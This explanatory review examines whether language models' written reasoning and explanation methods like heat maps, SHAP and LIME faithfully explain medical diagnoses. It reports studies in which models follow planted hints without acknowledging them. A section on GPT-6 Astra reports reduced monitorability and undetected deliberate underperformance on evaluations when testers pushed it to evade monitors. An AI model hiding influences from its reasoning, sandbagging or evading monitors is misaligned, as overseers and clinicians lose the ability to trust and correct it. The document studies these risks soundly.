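A faithful explanation may leave out calculations that did not affect the answer, but Barez and colleagues require it to meet four conditions. Each invented example below shows written reasoning about the man with back pain that fails one of them.

| Condition | What it requires | Reasoning that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Each stated step makes a difference to the answer | An auditor changes "no fever" to "high fever" in the text, and the model still answers "fracture" |
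| Causal dependence | The answer results from the stated reasoning | A referral letter suggests a fracture; the model adopts this and argues for it from the night pain |
| Completeness | The text discloses every important cause | The text cites the night pain but omits the patient's age, which moved fracture to the top |
| Soundness | The steps meet accepted standards of reasoning | "Arthritis can raise C-reactive protein, so this patient has no infection" |

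Barez and colleagues write that soundness isn't strictly required, because a model can itself reason badly, but they then call all four conditions, including soundness, jointly necessary. The first statement is more useful to an auditor, because a faithful account of a bad inference can alert a doctor to the mistake.

### Three ways a chain of thought goes wrong

A model sometimes writes reasoning that rationalises a biased answer. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers added the hint "the answer is 4" to a trigonometry problem. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4 and included an invented intermediate value of 0.8. An analysis of its internal activity indicated that it had worked backwards from the hint. Barez and colleagues call this type of failure actively misleading because the text describes a process that did not produce the answer.

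A model can also correct an error without recording the correction. It might calculate the long side of a triangle as 16, then use the right value, 13, a few lines later. The final answer is right, but anyone who followed the written steps would get a different one.

In other cases, the model uses a shortcut that its written reasoning leaves out. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, added 36 and 59, part of its internal computation resembled a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues consider such accounts incomplete rather than false, and potentially useful once someone has validated them.

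A careful reader can catch a silent correction because the written steps contradict each other. Someone has to change the prompt and rerun the model to expose a biased answer. An unstated shortcut may leave no sign in the text, and finding it requires tools that examine the model's internal activity. A hospital that uses a model over the internet usually can't examine that activity, so it could test for planted biases but not for shortcuts.

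Barez and colleagues trace these failures partly to the fact that a language model performs many computations in parallel, while its written reasoning is a single sequence of words. Several internal routes may lead to the same answer, and the text usually describes one of them. If an experimenter deletes a step, another route may still produce the same answer. They acknowledge that much of the evidence for this comes from small models.

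### How many papers rely on written reasoning

To measure how often papers assume that a chain of thought reflects the model's computation, Barez and colleagues collected the 1,000 most recent papers on the preprint server arXiv, up to June 2025, whose abstracts mentioned chain of thought. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, read extracts from each paper and assigned it one of five levels, from no claim about interpretability to a safety argument that depends on it. It classified 21.7% of the papers as making a central claim that would fail if the assumption were false, including 14 of the 35 medical papers (40%).

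The overall figure is probably too high. One of the researchers classified 100 of the papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and placed ten of them lower than the top two levels when GPT-4o had not. If GPT-4o put about 22 of those 100 papers in the top two levels, matching its rate in the full set, the researcher disagreed with nearly half of those labels. Most of the ten papers used chains of thought in their methods without claiming that these explained the model.

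Barez and colleagues made extra checks on the medical papers, but there were only 35, so the uncertainty is large, with a standard 95% interval of about 26% to 56%. An earlier version from July 2025, *CoT Is Not Explainability*, counted 16 of 42 medical papers and 244 of the 1,000. The survey supports the claim that a good number of medical researchers rely on written reasoning to explain the model. It doesn't show how common this is across medical AI systems, because it covered only papers that advertise chains of thought.

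### The experiments behind the argument

Researchers often show a language model a few solved examples before asking it a question. In the best-known early experiment, from 2023, Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in these examples so that the correct answer always had the same letter, such as B. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter for the new question too, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% when that letter was wrong. The written explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead gave reasons why the chosen option was correct.

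*The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, a blog post that is otherwise sceptical of this literature, accepts that the pattern altered the answers without appearing in the reasoning. This rules out the simple picture in which the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how altering a model's written reasoning affected its answers. The researchers used eight sets of multiple-choice questions and an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. The written steps clearly mattered in one algebra problem, in which 30% of people own a television and 24% of those people own at least four.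 The correct answer was 7.2%, but when the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model arrived at 6% and chose 4.67% from the options.

Lanham and colleagues found that the effect of written reasoning on the final answer varied widely by task. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions. They also tested whether the text helped for reasons other than its meaning. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots gave no gain in accuracy, so the extra computing time alone did not explain the benefit. Rewording the reasoning did little harm, which is evidence against a code hidden in the phrasing.

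They also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often after reasoning than the largest model did. A plausible explanation is that the largest model could already answer many of the questions without writing out any reasoning.

Experiments of this kind have two weaknesses. Lanham and colleagues could not independently check how the model reached its answers, so they could rule out particular forms of unfaithfulness but not prove faithfulness. Barez and colleagues add that edited reasoning may look unlike anything the model would write. A changed answer might then reflect the strangeness of the text rather than the importance of the edited step.

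In 2025, Chen and colleagues ran the hint experiment on models trained to reason at length. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes their design and repeats it more widely. Chen's team planted one of six kinds of hint in exam questions and graduate-level science questions, such as a user's suggested answer or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When the hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in about 39%. Chains that did not acknowledge the hint tended to be longer than those that did, so a long chain is not evidence that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

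Young tested 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. The rate also depended on the classification method, with three automated methods giving overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 answers. The figures of 25% and 39% are therefore measurements of two models by one method, and they don't carry over to whatever model a hospital uses.

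A second paper by Young, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), may matter more to clinicians. It examines a model's working text separately from the answer shown to the user. In 55.4% of the cases in which a model followed a misleading hint, words related to the hint appeared in the working text but not in the answer, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. When a vendor withholds the working text, as OpenAI did with o1, users can't see the text in which an influence is more likely to appear. Keyword matching is a crude test, though, because a model can mention a hint without acknowledging that it relied on it.

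All these questions come from general tests in which the experimenter knows what the bias is. Other researchers have run hint and deletion tests on medical questions.

### Does leaving out a hint make the reasoning unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, think hint experiments prove less than people assume. Any account in ordinary language has to compress what happens inside a model, so it will omit some influences. In their view, a text that omits the hint may be incomplete but still correctly describe how the model got from the question to the answer.

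In a repeat of the hint experiment with three small models, at least 80% of the reasoning chains counted as unfaithful under the usual scoring. Replacing those same chains with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and about 60% in one. So a fair number of the chains that never mentioned the hint still helped produce the answer.

A further test separates two routes by which a hint can act. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer. Then

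direct effect = *p*(question with hint, original reasoning) − *p*(question without hint, original reasoning)

indirect effect = *p*(question without hint, reasoning written under the hint) − *p*(question without hint, original reasoning).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *p* is 10% for the plain question with its original reasoning. It rises to 30% when the experimenter adds the hint but keeps that reasoning, and to 35% when the experimenter instead leaves out the hint and supplies the reasoning that the model wrote under its influence. The direct effect is 20 percentage points and the indirect effect is 25. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, Zaman and Srivastava used reasoning that did not mention the professor. They still found an indirect effect in all three models on all three sets of questions, which they would not have found if the reasoning were purely an afterthought.

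The researchers also sampled many chains for each question. The chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned the professor approached 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. They take the 90% figure as a sign that the omissions came from compression. This is weaker support, because a model that mentioned the hint in only one run out of five would reach 97% over 16 independent runs, and a clinician normally reads only one. All three models hardly ever mentioned hints in metadata or hints marked with black squares, however many chains the researchers sampled.

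Most of the models in the study were small, although some results held for two larger ones. The language model that judged whether a chain mentioned the hint was also unreliable. Only 36% of the chains it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it identified only 31% of the chains that did. When Zaman and Srivastava repeated the deletion tests on chains with no hint-related words, their conclusions held.

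Barez and colleagues cite this work and reply that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. The two sides disagree more about what "unfaithful" means than about the experiments. Completeness is one of Barez and colleagues' four conditions for faithfulness, so a chain that omits a decisive hint is unfaithful by their definition. Zaman and Srivastava would distinguish omission from unfaithfulness.

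Even when the written reasoning did produce the diagnosis, it may mislead a doctor. For example, a referral letter might say that a consultant suspects sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs. The model's reasoning never mentions the letter, but discusses the swollen lymph nodes at length and the weight loss only briefly. That text may have produced the diagnosis, and each sentence in it may be correct. The doctor would still take it for an independent second opinion, when the consultant's suspicion had partly shaped it. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* interprets the hint experiments in much the same way, as cases where hidden information influences individual choices along the chain and a reader who looks for logical gaps will have trouble finding any.

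### Reasoning the model cannot do without

Another reply is that when a problem is too hard for a model to solve without writing, the model has to use the text as working memory, so the important steps should appear there. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). Its researchers gave three models mathematics problems that were too hard for them, together with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer. Others required the model to do a calculation or solve a riddle, and the researchers measured beforehand whether each model could decipher them without writing anything.

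METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that a model could not use without written reasoning. In only three is it plausible that the model neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. In 2026, Dhoot tested 11 models in a replication of related work and likewise found that unfaithful use of hints was common when the hints were simple but close to the baseline when they required computation.

METR's standard is looser than the one in the earlier experiments. In one of its illustrations, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". A chain that multiplies 8 by 2 and then adds 7 passes because the calculation is visible, even if the stated reason for the multiplication is an invented dream. Under the stricter test of whether the chain mentions the clue, the models were unreliable even with complex clues. METR also had to use an unusual prompt to get them to use the clues consistently. Its result is good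 evidence that hard calculations leave traces in the text, but weaker evidence that the text accurately reports where its premises came from.

Whether this reassures a clinician depends on the diagnosis. A model may recognise a textbook description of gout at once, so changing or removing the reasoning it then writes might not change the answer. It is more likely to need written intermediate results to work out a mixed acid-base disorder from six laboratory values. As models improve, they can do more without writing out such steps. One rough check is to ask the model for the diagnosis without any written reasoning and see whether the answer stays the same.

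Barez and colleagues accept that in complex tasks the written steps can be part of the computation, and they want researchers to assess faithfulness task by task. They also discuss a model that reaches the right diagnosis by copying from similar cases in its training data and then justifies it with textbook medicine. Such an explanation could help a doctor verify the diagnosis, but it could also encourage too much trust and hide a systematic error. They recommend that people keep using chains of thought for communication and monitoring, and that anyone who presents one as an explanation also report tests of its faithfulness.

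They do not accept that people's tendency to rationalise makes faithfulness too much to ask of a model. Zohny also compares models with people in this way. Training can lead a model, deliberately or by accident, to keep an objective out of its written reasoning, and people don't normally undergo anything comparable. Researchers can also inspect a model's internal activity in ways that would be unacceptable with a person, so a closer match between text and computation is a reasonable technical goal.

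### What OpenAI reported about GPT-6 Astra

Both sides defend the use of written reasoning for monitoring, which became harder with at least one leading model in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that the model's "monitorability has decreased" compared with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well a reader of the chain of thought could detect misbehaviour. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought, which is less likely to contain incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected.

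OpenAI stresses that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. It found no sign of coded reasoning hidden in ordinary text. But *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the more detailed system card as reporting a decline on OpenAI's standard tests too, which include conditions where nobody encouraged the model to evade. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model besides reading its chain of thought, which is close to what Barez and colleagues recommend.

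These tests were designed to detect sabotage and similar misconduct, so they don't measure how well Astra's reasoning would explain a diagnosis. But they are evidence against the hope that written reasoning will become more revealing as models improve. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same network layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of the work before it writes anything. Several safety experts told the magazine that they worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until models' reasoning became completely opaque. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable.

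## The case for testing the system rather than explaining it

A hospital that doesn't trust a model's written reasoning can still measure how often its diagnoses are right. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued for relying mainly on such testing in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. In their view, current explanation methods are unlikely to help a doctor decide about an individual patient, and rigorous validation, including at hospitals that didn't help develop the system, is a more direct way to make it safe. They also cautioned against requiring explanations for clinical use.

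### Aspirin, lithium and other black boxes

The philosopher Alex John London defended a similar position in 2019 by pointing out that much of medicine already lacks an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors are justified in using such drugs because there is evidence that they work.

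Plausible explanations, meanwhile, have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller breast operations because they reasoned that removing more tissue would leave less cancer to come back. Clinical trials showed that this theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. They developed more cancer and died at a higher rate than the comparison group.

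London therefore opposes any blanket rule that medical AI must be explainable, or blanket preference for simpler models over more accurate ones. He still wants regulators to limit each system to the tasks on which researchers have tested it, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. He also wants prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time and compare the system with standard care. By his argument, even a perfectly faithful explanation could not replace such a trial, because the rule it describes might harm patients.

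The comparison with drugs is imperfect because developers often replace the model inside a diagnostic chain, as Microsoft did with MAI-DxO. Someone then has to show that a trial of the old version applies to the new one. Old trials of aspirin still apply because the tablet contains the same molecule as it did fifty years ago.

### How a heat map is made

Ghassemi and colleagues mainly criticise post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. For images, the explanation is usually a heat map (or saliency map), a coloured overlay marking the areas that most influenced the result.

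A common method, Grad-CAM, works on networks that detect learned patterns in an image. By its last layers, such a network has reduced the X-ray to a coarse grid. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026), one network's grid had 10 by 10 cells, and each cell held 1,024 numbers that recorded how strongly different patterns appeared there. Grad-CAM weights each pattern by how much the score for a disease would rise if that pattern were slightly stronger. In every cell, it multiplies each pattern's strength by its weight and adds up the results. It then sets negative totals to zero and stretches the grid over the X-ray as colours.

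Because of this addition, a heat map shows which areas of an image influenced a model's output but not what the model detected there. A total of 5 in a cell over the heart, for example, could come from a pattern that responds to an enlarged heart or from one that responds to a pacemaker wire, and the colour would be the same. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) argue for such methods in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, but they quote the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's complaint that heat maps do "not explain anything except where the network is looking".

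In many networks of this type, the average of all the cell totals, including the negative ones, equals the model's score for the disease minus a constant. The map therefore shows how the score is spread over the image and is not an independent check on it. A confident false alarm will have a bright area somewhere, as will a confident correct finding.

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether the position of a heatmap's bright areas could expose false alarms. They trained two networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them there, at Stanford, and at two hospitals in Hanoi. For each finding a network flagged, they measured how concentrated the bright areas were on the chest, then calculated how often a correct flag scored higher than a wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. For the network with the 10-by-10 grid, the correct flag scored higher 48% of the time at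 NIH, 49% at Stanford and 62% in Hanoi. Scoring flags by the network's own confidence was somewhat better, at 65%, 61% and 69%.

The better result in Hanoi did not improve error detection in practice. At NIH, the more concentrated maps had been slightly more likely to be wrong, so an error detector calibrated there used concentration as a sign of error. The relationship was reversed in Hanoi, and the detector performed worse there than one that ignored the maps.

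The researchers did not ask any radiologists to use the heat maps, and a radiologist might notice things that this measure misses. But a map that highlighted the shoulder or the edge of the film would have scored badly, and fewer than 3% of this network's flags had maps less concentrated on the chest than an even spread of colour would be. Maps that a reader could dismiss at a glance were therefore rare, even though around half or more of the flags at each site were wrong.

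### A worked Shapley score

For findings such as symptoms and blood results, developers often use SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly among the players. Suppose a model estimates the risk of endocarditis, an infection of the heart's inner lining, from two findings, fever and a heart murmur. In this invented example, the estimated risk is 10% with neither finding (the baseline), 30% with fever alone, 20% with a murmur alone, and 60% with both.

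The patient has both findings, so the method has to divide the extra 50 points between them. Because how much one finding adds depends on whether the other is already included, the method adds the findings in each possible order and averages the points each one adds.

| Order | Fever adds | Murmur adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fever first | 30 − 10 = 20 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| Murmur first | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
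| Average | 30 | 20 |

Fever gets 30 of the 50 points and the murmur gets 20. But these scores don't show how the findings interact. Alone, fever adds 20 points and the murmur adds 10. The other 20 appear only when both are present, and the method splits them equally. If a cardiologist listens again and hears no murmur, a doctor who subtracts its 20 points will expect a risk of 40%, but the model will give 30%.

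Hatherley and colleagues would say such a score is still worth having. They argue that science often relies on simplified models that are literally false, and they cite a study in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change. In this example, the doctor would correctly predict the direction of the change but get its size wrong.

The limit is more serious in a diagnostic chain. Suppose the model is the last stage, and an earlier stage reads "wife had fever last week" in the note and records "fever" as one of the patient's findings. The patient has only the murmur, so the risk should have been 20%, but the last stage gives 60%. The Shapley calculation again attributes 30 points to fever, which is correct for that stage. The score can't distinguish a real fever from an extraction error, because both reach the last stage as the same word. At most, the score shows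 the doctor that fever is worth checking.

Someone could instead calculate Shapley scores for the whole chain, with each sentence of the note as an input. The sentence about the wife would then receive the credit, and the error would be obvious. But a 20-sentence note has 1,048,576 combinations of included and omitted sentences, and exact scores require running the entire chain on each one. Software can test a sample of the combinations instead, but this makes the scores noisier, and the chain's variation from run to run adds more noise.

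### When explanation methods disagree

Another popular method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), alters the patient's findings many times and records the model's output for each version. It then fits a weighted sum of the findings to those outputs, counting versions close to the real patient more heavily. In the endocarditis example, suppose LIME counts only the real patient and the two versions that lack one finding. Removing the fever lowers the model's risk estimate from 60% to 20%, and removing the murmur lowers it to 30%. LIME then assigns 40 percentage points to the fever and 30 to the murmur.

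These scores add up to 70, although the risk is only 50 points above the baseline. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, warns that LIME's scores don't have to add up to the difference from the baseline, so a reader can't use the total to check that the scores are complete. It also warns that LIME can give different explanations for the same patient, because small changes in how it samples the altered versions affect the result.

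Both 30 and 40 are correct. SHAP averages a finding's effect on the output over every order in which the findings could be added, while this version of LIME measures how much the output changes when one finding is removed. A doctor who sees a number beside "fever" is unlikely to know which of these it means.

Real models show the same problem. Chapagai and colleagues applied Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP to the same X-rays and compared how concentrated each method's map was on the chest. For the grid-based network, Grad-CAM and SHAP largely agreed (rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement), while LIME differed from both. Grad-CAM was the outlier for the other network, a vision transformer, where LIME and SHAP agreed fairly well. So a hospital can't work out which method to trust on one model and assume the answer holds for others.

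Closely related explanation methods can also disagree. *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers* (2026) shows heatmaps from five variants of Grad-CAM and similar methods for one X-ray of an enlarged heart. The heatmaps highlight noticeably different areas, though a single image can't show how common this is.

Studies of blood tests and patient records also found that explanation methods disagree, but their comparisons are less clean. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* reported correlations of no more than 0.11 between SHAP, LIME and a third method. The third method measures how much accuracy falls across a whole test set when one finding is scrambled, so it should not be expected to match an explanation of one patient. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage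 Classification* (Alalawi, 2026) found that SHAP and LIME shared between one and four of their top five features. Alalawi compared SHAP's ranking for a group of patients with LIME's for one representative patient, which would produce some disagreement by itself. For one of his five models, the average overlap was only 2.5 features, when two random lists of five from his 12 features would share about two on average.

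The choice of method also depends on what counts as a good explanation. *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (da Silva, 2026) compared methods on images of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients. A refinement of Grad-CAM best matched the areas that pathologists had outlined as cancer. SHAP scored highest for faithfulness to the model on a perturbation test, which hides the pixels that a method ranks highest and measures how far the model's probability falls. A hospital that chose the method whose maps its pathologists found most plausible would therefore not have chosen the one that scored as most faithful.

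Hatherley and colleagues suggest combining several explanations so that no single one misleads the user. This could reduce random variation like LIME's. It is less promising when the methods measure different things. If one method gives fever 30 points and another gives it 40, the average has no clear meaning.

### What tests can detect when the parts change

External validation means running a system on patients from a hospital that did not supply its training data. It exposed a problem in Chapagai and colleagues' study, where the grid-based network detected 42% of cases of oedema, or excess fluid in the lungs, at NIH but only one of 121 at Stanford. The network could still rank the X-rays, as one with oedema had about an 83% chance of scoring higher than one without, but its cut-off for flagging oedema was wrong for Stanford. The researchers recommend resetting such cut-offs on a local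 sample before use. An interface that displays heat maps only beside positive findings would have shown no oedema heat map for the 120 missed cases.

A hospital could apply the same approach to a diagnostic chain by keeping a few hundred local cases with established diagnoses and rerunning them whenever the supplier replaces a part. This needs no access to the model's internal activity, and it catches faults that arise between parts, such as a new extraction model whose wording the search step handles poorly. But a worse overall result doesn't show which part is responsible, so the hospital also has to test steps separately, as Zhao and colleagues did with DeepRare's extraction of findings.

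A prospective trial can show what happens when doctors use the system, such as whether they order more scans or accept wrong diagnoses, which stored cases can't. But trials are slow. If a trial lasts two years and the supplier changes the model every six months, the hospital can either freeze the version and get results for a system that is already out of date, or allow updates and get results averaged over four versions. One compromise is to run the trial on one version and use stored cases to check that later versions are at least as accurate. This check would miss a version that is equally accurate but writes more persuasive rationales, which could make doctors more likely to accept its errors.

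*Subgroup testing.* Suppose a chain is right in 900 of 1,000 test cases, but in only 30 of the 50 patients taking drugs that can hide a fever. Its accuracy is 60% for them and about 92% for everyone else, a difference that the overall figure of 90% does not show. The man with back pain, who had taken paracetamol, belongs to the smaller group. To find the problem, someone has to think of checking this group and have enough such patients to test. After a component changes, a different group may be the weak one.

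After deployment, a hospital can rerun a fixed set of cases every week to check for changes that the supplier has not announced. It can also count how often the system proposes each disease, which requires no confirmed diagnoses. A system that almost never reports oedema in a ward full of heart patients is worth investigating. Missed diagnoses are harder to count, because a patient with an overlooked spinal infection may go to another hospital weeks later.

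### Where testing falls short

A system that is right for 90% of patients may still be wrong for the one a doctor is treating. Supporters of testing can reply that medicine always faces this difficulty. London notes that doctors routinely treat patients who differ from those in the trials, and use their judgement to adjust. Supporters can add that heat maps don't solve the problem. In Hanoi, 57% of the grid-based network's flags were wrong. That figure fell to 42% when Chapagai and colleagues kept only the half of the flags with the highest confidence, and to 50% when they kept only the half with the most concentrated heat maps.

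This is a good argument for confidence scores over heat maps, but it is not a good argument against showing a doctor intermediate outputs such as "no fever". The doctor may know something about this patient that the chain lost, and testing beforehand cannot supply that.

Patients and equipment also differ between hospitals. *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* describes a pneumonia model that had learned to recognise images from a device in an emergency room, where pneumonia was more common. This shortcut would have raised the model's score in tests on more images from the same source. External validation can expose the shortcut, but each hospital then has to collect its own confirmed cases, which may be hard for small hospitals. Explanations do little to reduce this work. Chapagai and colleagues found that heat maps shifted between hospitals,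 but the direction varied with the finding and the network, so a shift alone did not mean that the model had become less reliable.

After a patient is harmed, investigators will want to know what happened in that case, and they can learn almost nothing about it from an accuracy figure. Supporters of testing and supporters of explanation disagree less here than they seem to. When a drug injures someone, investigators can look up the dose and batch number without knowing how the drug works. A diagnostic chain can likewise log its versions, inputs and outputs without claiming to explain them, and it needs that log even if it was tested before use.

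Explanations may also be more useful to developers than to doctors. Ghassemi and colleagues accept this, and think explanations can help find faults and audit models. A developer can examine thousands of heat maps, suspect that the model relies on a shortcut, and confirm it by changing the images, whereas a doctor has one patient's map and little time. The evidence on whether explanations help doctors is mixed. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which heat maps made radiologists more accurate. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of 51 studies by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), links such explanations more clearly to clinicians' impressions than to their decisions.

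*Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons* (2026) compared three models that diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. Their predictions were almost identical, with correlations above 0.99, but LIME indicated that they relied on different parts of the images, with correlations below 0.26. The models would score about the same on a benchmark, but they might fail on different patients. The study used scans from a single site and only one explanation method, LIME, whose results can vary even for one model, so the real difference may be smaller.

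The strongest case for looking inside a model is an older example that London discusses. Rich Caruana and colleagues studied models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. A neural network ranked patients with asthma as lower risk than others. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the ranking to decide who could go home would have endangered patients with asthma. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model whose rules they could read and correct.

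London replies that the ranking was accurate for patients who receive the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a decision nobody had tested it on. He is right, but external validation on past records would not have revealed the danger, because the ranking would have been accurate at every hospital that treated asthma the same way. Someone could have found the danger in an afternoon by reading the rule, whereas a prospective trial could have revealed it only after sending some of these patients home.

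## Does the written reasoning determine the diagnosis?

Caruana's team could find the asthma problem by reading the model's rules because those rules produced its predictions. A doctor who reads a language model's chain of thought can't assume that the text produced the answer. Researchers check this with perturbation tests, in which they alter the question or the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In 2026, several groups ran such tests on medical questions.

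To test whether the answer depends on the reasoning, an experimenter has to change the reasoning itself. Changing a finding in the question tests whether the reasoning reflects that change. Some of the medical studies changed only the question but drew conclusions about the reasoning, which limits what we can infer from their results.

### From "acute" to "chronic" mountain sickness

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive of the medical tests in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*. They gave 14 language models 200 questions from each of four medical question sets, and used 30 kinds of edit to alter either the question or the written reasoning.

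Asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, correctly chose acetazolamide. The researchers then changed "acute" to "chronic" in the question. Chronic mountain sickness is a different disease, in which people who have lived at high altitude for years produce too many red blood cells. The model began its new reasoning by stating that mountain sickness is "also known as acute mountain sickness". It then discussed treatment of the acute disease and chose acetazolamide again.

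Xu and colleagues call this outcome decoupling. They tested for it with three types of edit: changing the patient's age or sex, reversing a finding ("reports" becomes "does not report"), and replacing a word for severity or duration with its opposite ("mild" becomes "severe"). After each edit, they checked whether the new reasoning mentioned the new detail and whether the final answer changed. The Chain-Decoupling Rate is the share of these edits after which neither happened. "Chain" means the chain of thought behind one answer, not a diagnostic chain of several steps.

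The researchers could calculate the rate for 11 of the models, using 10,615 edited questions.

| | Answer stays the same | Answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the new detail | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning doesn't mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

The Chain-Decoupling Rate was 72.9%. It ranged from 25.6% to 95.9% between models, and nine of the 11 scored above 68%. Two of the highest-scoring models wrote only about 21 words of reasoning, compared with about 160 for the whole group, so they had little room to mention anything. Without those two, the rate was 68.5%.

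The researchers detected mentions by matching words, which would miss paraphrases such as "a longer disease course" for "chronic". To check this, they had a language model judge whether the reasoning used the edited detail in any wording. The rate was 74.3%, so word matching doesn't explain the result.

### What an unchanged answer can mean

In most of these cases the original answer was still acceptable. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions, and for 98.5% of them, including some that one or both found ambiguous, neither thought the correct answer had clearly changed. For 60.4%, they agreed that the original answer was definitely still correct. In the mountain sickness example, doctors have also used acetazolamide to treat the chronic disease, so the model's second answer is defensible even though its reasoning is about the wrong illness.

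Xu and colleagues expected this, so they examined the text as well as the answer. They argue that faithful reasoning should mention a clinically meaningful change even when the answer stays the same. That is fair for "acute" and "chronic", but less so for many of the other edits. More than half of them changed only the patient's age or sex, judging by how often each rule found something to change. If a question asks which enzyme a drug blocks, a doctor explaining the answer would have no reason to mention that the patient is now 75 instead of 45. Other edits produced odd questions. One rule turns "presents with chest pain" into "does not present with chest pain", and it is reasonable for a model to treat this as a typing error. Of the two clinicians, one judged 26.9% of the edited questions invalid and the other 5.6%.

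Using the rate as evidence that reasoning doesn't drive answers has a more basic problem. In the mountain sickness example, the reasoning and the answer are both about the acute disease, so the text may well have produced the answer. The model misread the question, and a doctor who read the text could have noticed, just as a doctor could notice "no fever" in the back-pain case. The 16.6% of edits after which the answer changed but the text didn't mention the new detail are more suggestive, though other changes in the text may have changed the answer.

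A stronger test would use edits that should change the diagnosis. *MedEinst* (2026) contains pairs of cases built this way. In one pair, the long description of symptoms stays the same, but the patient's history changes from a collapsed lung to deep vein thrombosis. A model that gives the same diagnosis for both has missed the decisive finding.

A changed answer can be a bad sign too. The clinicians also examined 75 answers that had changed after an edit, and both judged ten of them harmful. In one, the answer for a patient with signs of sepsis changed from urgent to non-urgent after an edit to the patient's age or sex.

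### Editing the reasoning itself

Xu and colleagues also tested the link between reasoning and answer directly. They cut the reasoning short, deleted a step, changed a number, swapped two steps or inserted an irrelevant sentence, and let the model continue. The median effect on accuracy across all 14 models was about zero, and accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points for 11 of them.

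But accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change, for example if an edit makes ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right. Qwen2.5-14B, a model from Alibaba, changed 17% of its answers when the researchers cut its reasoning short, compared with 1% when they inserted an irrelevant sentence. For Google's Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 11% and 3%. So the text seems to have mattered for a minority of these models' answers, which can't be seen from accuracy alone.

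The experiment may also underestimate the effect, because the models still had the question and could write the missing steps again. And none of the edits reversed a clinical finding in the reasoning. Xu and colleagues describe one type of edit as replacing a decisive word, but it shifts a randomly chosen number, which under their rule could be the "2" in "Step 2".

In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) reversed clinical findings in the reasoning of two models that answer questions about medical images, Microsoft's LLaVA-Med and Google's MedGemma. Each model first wrote its reasoning about a scan. Another language model then changed one clinical detail in that text, such as the side of the body or whether a mass was present, and identified the answer the edited text implied. For example, if the edited reasoning for "Is there a mass?" described a scan without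 one, the implied answer was "no".

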